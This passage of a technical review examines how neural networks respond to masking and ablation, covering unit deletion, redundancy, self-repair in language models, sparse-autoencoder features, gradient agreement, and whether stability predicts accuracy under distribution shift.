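Overall accuracy can hide how much a network depends on a unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted single units from AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when deleted.

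The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some loss by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by rotating the layer's representation at random, deleting one coordinate and rotating back, which removes a random mixture of many units. Deleting a single unit caused a larger loss in the worst-hit class than deleting a random mixture did, although the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The larger loss in the worst-hit class is good evidence that individual units specialise.

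Zhou and colleagues also deleted units in the order that most damaged a chosen class. Deleting five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting random units made a negligible difference. The layer has 256 units, so ten random units include, on average, fewer than one of the ten that matter most to a given class. Accuracy can therefore stay flat under random deletion even if each class depends on a small group of units.

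Their dropout experiment only partly supports the distributed reading. Switching off half of the last convolutional layer's units during training greatly reduced the largest class loss from deleting any one of them, so dropout spread the evidence within that layer. But the largest class losses in the layer before it grew, and the network became 2 percent less accurate. Dropout in one layer may therefore partly move the concentration of evidence to another.

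### Diffused redundancy

A later set of experiments asked how much of a layer one needs for a new task. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet and kept a random subset of the units in the second-to-last layer. They then trained a new linear classifier on those units for another image collection. Their measure is the share of units that one can drop on these terms:

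$$\mathrm{DR}(\delta)=1-\frac1d\,\min\Big\{f:\ \frac{1}{|M_f|}\sum_{m\in M_f}\frac{T(m\odot h)}{T(h)}\ge\delta\Big\}$$

Here d is the number of units in the representation h, M_f is the set of masks that keep exactly f units, and T is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the units it receives. With δ = 0.9, the classifier must keep, on average, 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues estimated the measure from five random subsets of units at each of several sizes.

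| Units one can drop at δ = 0.9 | Layer size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

On CIFAR-10, a random 20 percent of ResNet-50's units gave accuracy within 5 percent of the full layer's, and about 205 units were enough to reach 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy. On Flowers, which has 102 classes, reaching 90 percent took about 1,640 units from the same representation. Redundancy therefore depends on both the representation and the task. This is probably partly because a linear classifier for ten classes needs at most nine directions, while one for 102 classes can use 101.

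Nanda and colleagues also used CKA to compare random subsets of units with the full layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on worst-case perturbations, 10 percent of the units gave a score above 0.9. If the units were independent and equally variable, a fraction q of them would give a score of √q given enough images, or about 0.32 for 10 percent. The units must therefore overlap heavily, at least in the strong directions that dominate CKA. For each network, CKA was about the same on all four image datasets although classification accuracy varied, so a high score does not show that the subset keeps everything a task needs.

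Dropout seems to contribute little to the redundancy. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found almost no difference in redundancy. Narrowing the last layer reduced it, and when the layer had only eight units, the network needed more than 90 percent of them. They conjecture that wide layers naturally produce redundancy. This is consistent with Maass and Chizat's theorem, which suggests that a large network may be stable simply because it is large.

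As in Zhou's experiments, the classes lost unequal amounts of accuracy, which the average doesn't show. Nanda and colleagues measured the spread of accuracy across classes with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every class has the same accuracy. The coefficient rose as they dropped units, because the loss in accuracy came mainly from a few classes.

### Information that is present and information that is used

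Morcos and colleagues tested what a fixed network uses by deleting its units. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier on each subset of units, which tests what information the subset contains. Suppose ten units carry the same feature but the network's classifier uses only one of them. Deleting that unit from the fixed network destroys the prediction, but a classifier retrained on the remaining units recovers it from the other nine.

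If a fixed classifier still works after units are deleted, the information it needs is still there, and a retrained classifier should find it too unless it has too little training data. Stability in the fixed network is therefore stronger evidence than stability after retraining that the network relies on distributed features. But information that is present and unused can still matter for robustness if someone retrains the network. For example, Zhang and Bottou's fine-tuning with large dropout relied on features that the network already had.

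Retraining also corrects side effects of the deletion. Setting half of the units to zero without rescaling the rest gives later layers an unusually small input, which may cause some of the fixed network's errors. Testing the same network on the same labels with and without retraining would show how much of the drop in performance comes from missing information. The existing results do not allow this comparison, because Nanda and colleagues used different tasks from the one their networks were trained on.

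### Later components can compensate

A fixed network can also be stable because its later parts compensate for the deletion. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly in language models. They usually delete larger components, such as attention layers (which move information between tokens) or the individual heads within those layers, rather than single units.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured the logit, or raw score, of the model's original top answer. A later attention layer often raised its contribution to that score. Late feedforward layers, which normally lowered the score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they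 restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour in the small language model GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused it. The Hydra experiments found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it might still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later components. They define

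$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

Some of this compensation requires no backup. Before computing its scores, a language model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Deleting a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

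McGrath and colleagues conclude that, in studies like Morcos's, a small loss after a deletion does not show that the deleted component was unimportant, because later layers may compensate most for important components. It is unclear how far this applies to the convolutional networks that Morcos tested. A mask that removes half of all units also removes about half of any backups, so compensation probably explains stability under light masks better than under heavy ones. If the mask covers only the units that feed the final classifier, there is nothing later to compensate.

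### Telling compensation from redundancy

Suppose an intact network gives an answer a score of 1.0, and deleting component A lowers the score to 0.8. Three arrangements with a second component, B, would produce this result:

- With redundant copies, A adds 0.2 and B, which stands for all the other copies, adds 0.8.
- With a backup, A adds 1.0 and B adds nothing, but B adds 0.8 once A is gone.
- With a counterweight, A adds 1.0, B subtracts 0.8 for as long as A is active, and the rest of the network adds a constant 0.8.

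Further interventions separate them. "Frozen" here means that B keeps the output it had in the intact network.

| Score after the intervention | Redundant copies | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A deleted, B frozen | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B deleted alone | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| A and B deleted | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Freezing shows whether B reacted to the deletion, and deleting B alone shows whether it is a backup or a counterweight.

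Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three heads mainly promote the right name. Deleting them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight heads lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Deleting both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The freezing result is the better evidence of compensation, because deleting two sets of redundant copies can also do disproportionate damage if the later layers need only one set.

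To find backups, Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much more their deletion mattered once the three main heads were gone. A random known backup outranked a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best measure that used only the intact model. The method is less reliable elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, its scores agreed with the results of freezing in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

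*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the compensation in the same GPT-2 task to two heads that normally suppress the name that the main heads promote. When the main heads are deleted, these two heads suppress the name less, which offsets part of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of such counterweights. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activation in steps from its value a on the given statement towards its value a′ on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If v is the activation they impose, the position on this scale is

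$$\lambda=\frac{a+a'-2v}{a'-a}$$

which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution E of a later unit r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later units and directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three positions also predicted two others fairly well. This is evidence against backups that switch on only after a threshold. But Ahmad and colleagues call any unit with a negative slope a counterweight, even one that contributes nothing in the intact model and helps only as the signal weakens. A gradual backup would behave this way. They also tested only one task in these four models, on units selected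 for their links to words about truth and falsity.

Their scale also shows why setting a unit to zero may not simply remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement, well past the value for the opposite answer, and to λ = 2 for the false statement, which strengthens the signal. Two studies that replace deleted activations differently can therefore find different amounts of compensation in the same model.

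### Masking features instead of units

One unit may be part of many features, so masking units tests features only indirectly. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as a feature and can mask it by removing it from the sum.

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. In this literature, a "stable" feature is one that reappears across training seeds, which is a different property from stability under masking.

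In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured both how stable features are across random seeds and what happens when they are masked. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers masked four of them for every stable one. Masking the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction of the layer's activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

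Compensation by later layers cannot explain the reconstruction result, because reconstruction involves no later layers. Masking a single unstable feature has little effect, but that does not mean these features are noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, as a group, the unstable features occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of the representation in every run, and they suggest that each autoencoder divides this region differently. An effective number of parts based on such features would therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed.

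Random masking can also change which features an autoencoder learns. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in the training text to break up words that usually occur together. Such co-occurrence can cause "feature absorption", in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on the word "lion". The masking reduced absorption and narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. This is some evidence that training with masks makes features more robust to distribution shift, but it concerns the autoencoder's description of the language model, not the features the model itself relies on.

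## Do gradients that stay the same under masking mark robust features?

Computing gradients can also help find the features that a network relies on. The gradient of a class score with respect to a layer's units gives the rate at which the score changes with each unit's activation. Some researchers expect the gradients for robust features to stay much the same when the input is masked, and those for unreliable features to vary.

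To measure this, a researcher makes K randomly masked copies of an image and computes the gradient g_k of the same class score for each copy. The agreement between the gradients is the squared length of their mean divided by their mean squared length:

$$G=\frac{\left\|\frac1K\sum_k g_k\right\|^2}{\frac1K\sum_k\|g_k\|^2}$$

G is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/K if they are all at right angles. Unrelated gradients in a large layer are nearly at right angles, so with K = 30 masks the chance value of G is about 0.03. The corrected value (KG − 1)/(K − 1) is close to zero for unrelated gradients, whatever the number of masks.

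*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses the same ratio to compare the gradients of different training examples with respect to a network's weights. For a ResNet-50 learning ImageNet, the ratio across 50,000 examples peaked at about 0.0008, which is 40 times the chance value. They also found that a single ratio for a whole network can mislead. When AlexNet memorised random data, its overall ratio was surprisingly high, although the ratio in the first few layers was close to chance.

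G depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. If all the gradients point the same way but half of them are a tenth as long as the rest, G is only 0.60. Reporting the average cosine between pairs of gradients alongside G would separate the two effects.

### Averaging gradients over random masks

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) make the main argument for treating persistent gradients as a sign of robust features in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They distinguish "object-aware" features, which belong to the object in the picture and matter to many networks, from features specific to one network. Hiding random pixels destroys fine detail but preserves an image's layout and general texture. They therefore expect the gradients on object-aware features to persist, while those on network-specific features fluctuate from mask to mask and average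 out.

They computed the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to a middle layer for 30 masked copies of each image, with 10 or 30 percent of the pixels hidden, and summed the gradients. The features that ranked highly in one network were also important in others. Changes aimed at these features made other ordinary networks misclassify images 9.5 percentage points more often than earlier methods did, and networks trained to resist worst-case perturbations 12.8 points more often. Combining gradients from masked copies also worked much better than using the gradient from the whole image.

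This is good evidence that masking helps to find features that several networks share. It is weaker evidence that those features have stable gradients, because Wang and colleagues did not report how closely the gradients agreed across masks, and they removed the information needed to work this out when they rescaled each sum to a length of 1. A feature can also have a high average gradient even if its gradient varies widely between masks. For example, a feature with a gradient of 1 under 30 percent of masks and 0 under the rest has an average of 0.3, so it ranks above a feature with a gradient of 0.2 under every mask.

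Shared features also need not survive a distribution shift. The networks all learned from ImageNet photographs, so they could share a shortcut. For example, they might all recognise leopards by their coats, which are missing from a pencil sketch. The gradient for the coat should also persist under these masks, since the masks preserve general texture. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, hiding 30 percent of single pixels removes much less information than hiding 30 percent of the patches.

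### What agreement measures

The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, so it is the same under every mask and G is exactly 1. This is true even of a function that copies a single input, although hiding that input destroys the output. Gradient agreement measures how little the inputs interact, not how widely the evidence is spread across them. In a function written as a sum of products, only the terms that multiply inputs together can make the gradient change.

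Redundancy can have the opposite effect. Take two inputs that are each 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is hidden, and a function that needs only one of them:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=1-x_2$$

With both cues visible, the output is 1 and the gradient for x₁ is 0, because x₂ is already enough to produce that output. Hiding x₂ makes the function rely on x₁ instead, which keeps the output at 1 but changes the gradient for x₁ from 0 to 1.

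The same calculation works for other simple functions. In this table every input is 1 before masking, each survives with probability 0.5, and G is the value for a very large number of masks:

| Function | Relative standard deviation of the output | Gradient agreement G |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one input | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average of ten inputs | 0.32 | 1 |
| Either of two inputs | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Any of ten inputs | 0.03 | 0.002 |
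| All of four inputs (their product) | 3.87 | 0.125 |

The function that needs any one of ten inputs has by far the most stable output and by far the least stable gradients. With only 30 masks, there is a 72 percent chance that all its gradients are zero, which makes G undefined (0/0). Chatterjee and Zielinski set their ratio to 0 in that case, so a gradient that never changed would get the lowest possible score.

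The gradients for a leopard's coat may or may not stay the same under masking, depending on how the network uses the coat. If it adds up evidence for the coat from every patch, the gradients agree perfectly, but if it only detects whether any patch shows the coat, they hardly agree at all. In both cases, the coat is useless for recognizing a leopard in a sketch.

The two-cue example suggests another reason why the masked average beat the plain gradient. When both cues are visible, the plain gradient is zero for each, as if neither mattered, but the average over masks is 0.5 for each. Masking may therefore have helped Wang and colleagues not only by averaging out model-specific features but also by revealing redundant ones, whose gradients change under masking.

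Gradient agreement still has some value, because a unit whose gradient stays the same has the same effect whichever other features are present. This is close to what Hinton's group wanted from dropout. If a distribution shift removes some features, the unit still moves the output in the same direction. But that helps only if the unit's own feature still predicts the label, which G does not measure. G also penalises a backup feature that starts to matter when another disappears, even though such a feature is useful after a shift.

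Agreement between gradients can also help in training, by helping a network learn to use a feature. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained a network on medical scans together with features from a second, fixed network, and hid random channels of this combined input. They proved that, under certain conditions, the trained network cannot end up ignoring the fixed network's features. One condition is that the weight gradients with and without the original scan do not oppose each other. The proof separately assumes that the fixed network's features stay reliable across scanners.

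### The choice of layer and scale

In most image classifiers, the class scores are a linear function of the second-to-last layer. The gradient of a score with respect to that layer is a fixed list of weights, so G is 1 for every image and every mask, whatever the network has learned. G is informative only for gradients with respect to earlier layers or the input.

At those earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the scale of the units. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) showed that rewriting a network can change its internal gradients while leaving the function it computes exactly the same. For example, if one multiplies a unit's activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, its gradient becomes 10 times smaller.

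Suppose a layer has two units. The gradient for the first is always 1, and the gradient for the second is +1 or −1 equally often, so G is 0.5. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 lowers G to about 0.01, and dividing it by 10 raises G to 0.99, though neither change alters the network's behaviour.

Kim's experiments mostly concerned gradients with respect to weights. In one, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but ranking their attention heads by gradient size gave different sets of 22 heads to remove. The sets differed in only four heads, yet one pruned network was 94.84 percent accurate and the other 50.92 percent, about the same as guessing.

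Gradients with respect to the input do not have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes. For internal layers, one remedy is to multiply each unit's gradient by its activation on the whole image before computing G, so that the two changes of scale cancel.

### Whether gradients point to the features a network needs

Gradient agreement is of little use if the gradients highlight the wrong features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used masks to test whether gradients highlight the right ones. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the input gradient, kept only the top-ranked pixels, and trained a new network on the masked images. They trained a second network on images that kept only the bottom-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate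 than the second.

In ResNets with standard training, by contrast, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. This held on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, as long as the researchers kept less than 40 percent of the image. In small fully connected networks, ranking pixels by gradient size identified useful ones in photographs of house numbers, but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

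By contrast, in networks trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training), the largest gradients consistently marked the more useful pixels. Training on larger perturbations increased this difference in usefulness.

Like the experiments that retrained classifiers on subsets of units, this test measures what information the pixels contain, not what the original network used. The pattern of kept pixels could also reveal the class by itself, as the outline of a mask can. This might favour adversarially trained networks, because their gradients tend to follow objects more closely.

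Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the useful region in advance. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that carries no information. The networks were 99.99 percent accurate, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

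The gradients of the standard networks still highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, they highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, even when its position varied.

Masking the square pattern therefore shows that the network doesn't need what is there, but the gradient shows that it would still respond if something else appeared there.

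Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, half of the blocks can contain the signal, and each example has it in just one of them. They showed that there is a best-separating classifier whose gradient has the same size in all of those blocks, for every example. The pattern of gradient sizes is therefore constant across examples, so it cannot show which block contains the signal in a particular example.

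### Gradient fragility in relevant and irrelevant regions

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, measured how stable gradients are in regions that annotators had marked as relevant or irrelevant. They call an input gradient fragile if a small change to the input can move it a long way. More precisely, the fragility δ is a bound that satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)-\nabla_x f(x')\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within a distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

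A fragility of zero means the function is linear near x. Fragility is a worst-case measure over small changes, not an average over random masks.

They compared eight training methods, most of which discourage a network from using the irrelevant regions. Some penalise large gradients there, others penalise changes in the output, and the three newest limit how much the gradient can change. Each cell in the table gives the fragility in irrelevant regions divided by that in relevant ones, followed by the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. That accuracy tends to be low when a network relies on a shortcut.

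| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.497 / 22.4% | 0.851 / 48.4% | 0.933 / 51.7% | 0.909 / 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.565 / 85.4% | 0.992 / 68.3% | 0.835 / 63.0% | 0.970 / 64.8% |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 0.570 / 85.3% | 0.995 / 70.8% | 0.879 / 64.6% | 1.023 / 61.9% |
| Output penalty | 0.645 / 83.7% | 0.802 / 67.5% | 0.929 / 69.6% | 0.971 / 72.4% |
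| Output and gradient penalties | 0.536 / 88.1% | 0.785 / 70.1% | 0.941 / 70.9% | 0.904 / 76.0% |
| Gradient change, random search | 0.339 / 88.9% | 0.997 / 69.5% | 0.869 / 78.2% | 0.984 / 66.5% |
| Gradient change, directed search | 0.321 / 89.5% | 0.985 / 70.5% | 0.889 / 66.7% | 0.733 / 79.2% |
| Gradient change, guaranteed bound | 0.024 / 94.7% | 0.003 / 78.1% | 0.842 / 71.5% | 0.914 / 82.3% |

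Decoy MNIST contains images of digits and Decoy DERM contains images of skin, both with an artificial shortcut added. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and Plant of plants.

On the two artificial datasets, the best network's gradients are less stable in the relevant regions than in the irrelevant ones. The ratio is close to zero, but it should be above 1 if stable gradients marked robust features. On Decoy MNIST, the gradients are about 40 times more fragile in the relevant regions. This is probably because a network that ignores a region has a gradient of zero there, and a gradient that is always zero is perfectly stable.

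Ghitu and colleagues treat a low ratio as a good sign because it suggests that the network has learned to ignore the irrelevant region. On Decoy MNIST, the ratio ranks all eight methods in the same order as their worst-group accuracy. The relationship is much weaker elsewhere, with a rank correlation between low ratio and high accuracy of 0.45 on Plant and 0.12 on each of the other two datasets. These correlations are rough, because some accuracies varied by more than 20 points between runs.

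Low fragility can accompany poor learning, as it did on ISIC. The network trained with the simple gradient penalty had by far the lowest fragility in the irrelevant regions, about 0.002 compared with 0.4 or more for every other method, but its worst-group accuracy was the second lowest. Ghitu and colleagues explain that this network was also insensitive to the relevant regions, so it learned poorly from both.

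Their fragility figures are also guaranteed upper bounds, which can be much larger than the true values. The last method in the table trains the network to reduce these bounds, which is probably part of why its ratios are so low.

### Stable but concentrated gradients

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured how concentrated gradients are as well as how stable. For a network with a single unit, f(x) = H(w·x), they derived the bound

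$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

where H″ is the curvature of the unit's activation function. The bound depends on the overall length of the weight vector but not on how the weight is spread. It is the same for one weight of 1 as for a hundred weights of 0.1. It is also much less informative for masks than for slight noise, because hiding half of the pixels typically moves an image by about 70 percent of its own length.

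Their experiments compared standard with adversarial training and measured how concentrated the gradients were using the Gini coefficient, which approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the gradient. Adversarial training raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ten ImageNet classes. On all three datasets, the gradients of the adversarially trained models also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. The more stable gradients were thus also more concentrated, the opposite of what the distributed reading would suggest.

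The result depends on what the change in gradients is compared with. Relative to the change in the network's output, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were slightly less stable on all three datasets. This may be partly because adversarial training makes the output change less, so the divisor is smaller.

Bhusal and colleagues also made gradients more stable under noise, without changing much else, by adding a filter that blurs an early layer's activations during adversarial training. The gain in stability was clearest on the ImageNet classes, where the Gini coefficient rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. Accuracy on those classes fell from 70.8 to 66.6 percent on ordinary images and rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent under worst-case perturbations.

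## Does stability predict accuracy under distribution shift?

Whatever a stability score measures, it would be useful if it predicted how accurate a network will be on data unlike its training data. Studies of this tend to mix three questions:

1. For one network, does stability rank datasets by how accurate the network will be on them?
2. For one dataset, does it rank networks?
3. Within one network, does it rank features by how well they will work after a distribution shift?

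A company that wants to know whether its network is failing at a new site needs only the answer to the first question. The claim that stable representations rely on robust features depends on the answers to the second and third.

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary data (new examples from the same source as the training data) are usually also more accurate after a distribution shift. Stability is therefore mainly interesting if it improves on predictions made from ordinary accuracy alone.

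### Ranking datasets for one network

The evidence is strongest for the first question. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*, studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image. They wanted to estimate a detector's accuracy on a new dataset without labels, using what they call the box stability score:

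1. Run the detector on an image and record its boxes.
2. Run it again with dropout on its feature maps, the grids of activations inside the network. For their main detector, the best dropout rate was 0.15, applied after two of the network's stages.
3. Match the boxes from the two runs in pairs, so that the pairs overlap as much as possible.
4. Average the overlap over all pairs and images. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so two squares 100 pixels wide and 10 pixels apart have an overlap of 0.82.
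5. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from stability on labelled datasets, then use it to predict accuracy on the new one.

The measure of accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes.

Fitting the line requires many datasets, so Yang and colleagues synthesised them from ten collections of vehicle pictures. They drew sets of 250 images from each collection and altered each set in three random ways, such as rotating the images or changing their brightness. Across these synthesised sets, stability explained more than 94 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² > 0.94). They then left out one collection at a time and predicted the detector's accuracy on that collection's original images. They did the same with nine collections of pedestrian pictures.

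| Average error in predicted accuracy (points) | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Next best method | 4.46 | 3.42 |
| Guessing the average accuracy on the other collections | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The last row is derived from the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report. For vehicles, box stability halves the error of a plain guess, but the next best method, which uses the detector's confidence, hardly improves on a guess, so it was a weak baseline. For pedestrians, the confidence-based method is much better than a guess, and stability has almost no advantage over it. Stability gave the smaller error on only four of the nine pedestrian collections. On one collection where the true accuracy was 11.8, its prediction was off by 6.3 points.

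The result also depends on the detector. When one detector used a transformer backbone, the stability-based method had an error of 4.69 points on vehicles, compared with 3.44 for the best confidence-based method. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout may disturb attention layers less.

The score could hide serious failures because it averages only over matched pairs. If dropout removes half of the boxes and leaves the rest in place, the score is still perfect.

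Ordinary accuracy is no use for this first question because a single number for each detector cannot rank datasets. Stability should instead be compared with confidence, and it does well in that comparison. Adding a confidence score to box stability left the error on vehicles almost unchanged, at 2.24 points. The change in a detector's confidence under dropout was a worse predictor than the movement of its boxes, probably because an overconfident detector stays confident even when its boxes move.

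### Why difficult images could explain the correlation

Image difficulty alone could produce this correlation. In a dark or cluttered picture, the edges of a car are harder to locate, so the detector is more likely to misplace the box and a small disturbance is more likely to move it.

A two-class classifier gives a simple example. Call the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's its lead. Suppose that the lead varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, and that dropout adds random noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three datasets differ only in their average lead:

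| Dataset | Average lead | Accuracy | Answers unchanged under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| Medium | 1 | 84% | 90% |
| Easy | 2 | 98% | 97% |

Stability ranks the datasets perfectly by accuracy, although the network, its features and the dropout noise are the same in every row. It would do so whether the network's evidence was distributed or concentrated. Yang and colleagues similarly say that an environment is harder for a detector if the detector's outputs are less robust to the disturbance.

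Other disturbances give the same pattern, as one would expect if difficulty is the cause. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotated images or removed their colour instead of using dropout. They also found that, across datasets, a given classifier's accuracy correlated strongly with the consistency of its answers.

None of this matters much to someone monitoring a network in use, because they want to know how difficult the new data is. But the method needs about 50 images to work well. On single images, Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between stability and accuracy. The correlation may also disappear where the detector finds almost nothing.

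### Single images and single answers

Test-time dropout has been used more often to judge single inputs than whole datasets, with mixed results. When Kamath and colleagues used it to decide which questions a model should answer, low variance was the worst of their three confidence scores.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, used dropout to detect images of classes missing from the training data. They averaged a classifier's probabilities over 30 runs with dropout and calculated the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. This detected unfamiliar classes better than the top probability from a single run without dropout. But the entropy of that single run did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from using entropy rather than dropout.

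The dropout runs helped most with classes that were easy to detect. The viceroy butterfly was among the hardest. Every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs, a class in the training data. Random masks are unlikely to expose this error, because the two species share nearly all their visible features.

Galil and colleagues also compared 525 classifiers using the top probability from a single run. Of the factors they examined, ordinary accuracy correlated best with the ability to detect unfamiliar classes, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, this correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43.

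A more targeted stability test has done better on language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where researchers already knew something about how the model finds the answer. One was the name task from the self-repair experiments, where part of the model's representation encodes whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues copied this part from a new prompt into several other prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the model then gave the name in the corresponding position. If it did so consistently, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was right.

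This method keeps one known feature fixed and changes everything around it, whereas a random mask may remove the feature itself. It was the best predictor in 8 of 10 tests on shifted prompts. When the names came from another language, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the model's confidence. Its advantage was much smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers know less about the mechanism. It generally works only where someone has already identified the feature that matters.

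### Ranking networks on one dataset

Correlations are harder to interpret when they compare networks, because ordinary accuracy may be behind both stability and accuracy after the shift. Let r_SA be the correlation between stability and accuracy after the shift, r_SO that between stability and ordinary accuracy, and r_OA that between the two accuracies. The correlation that remains once ordinary accuracy is known is

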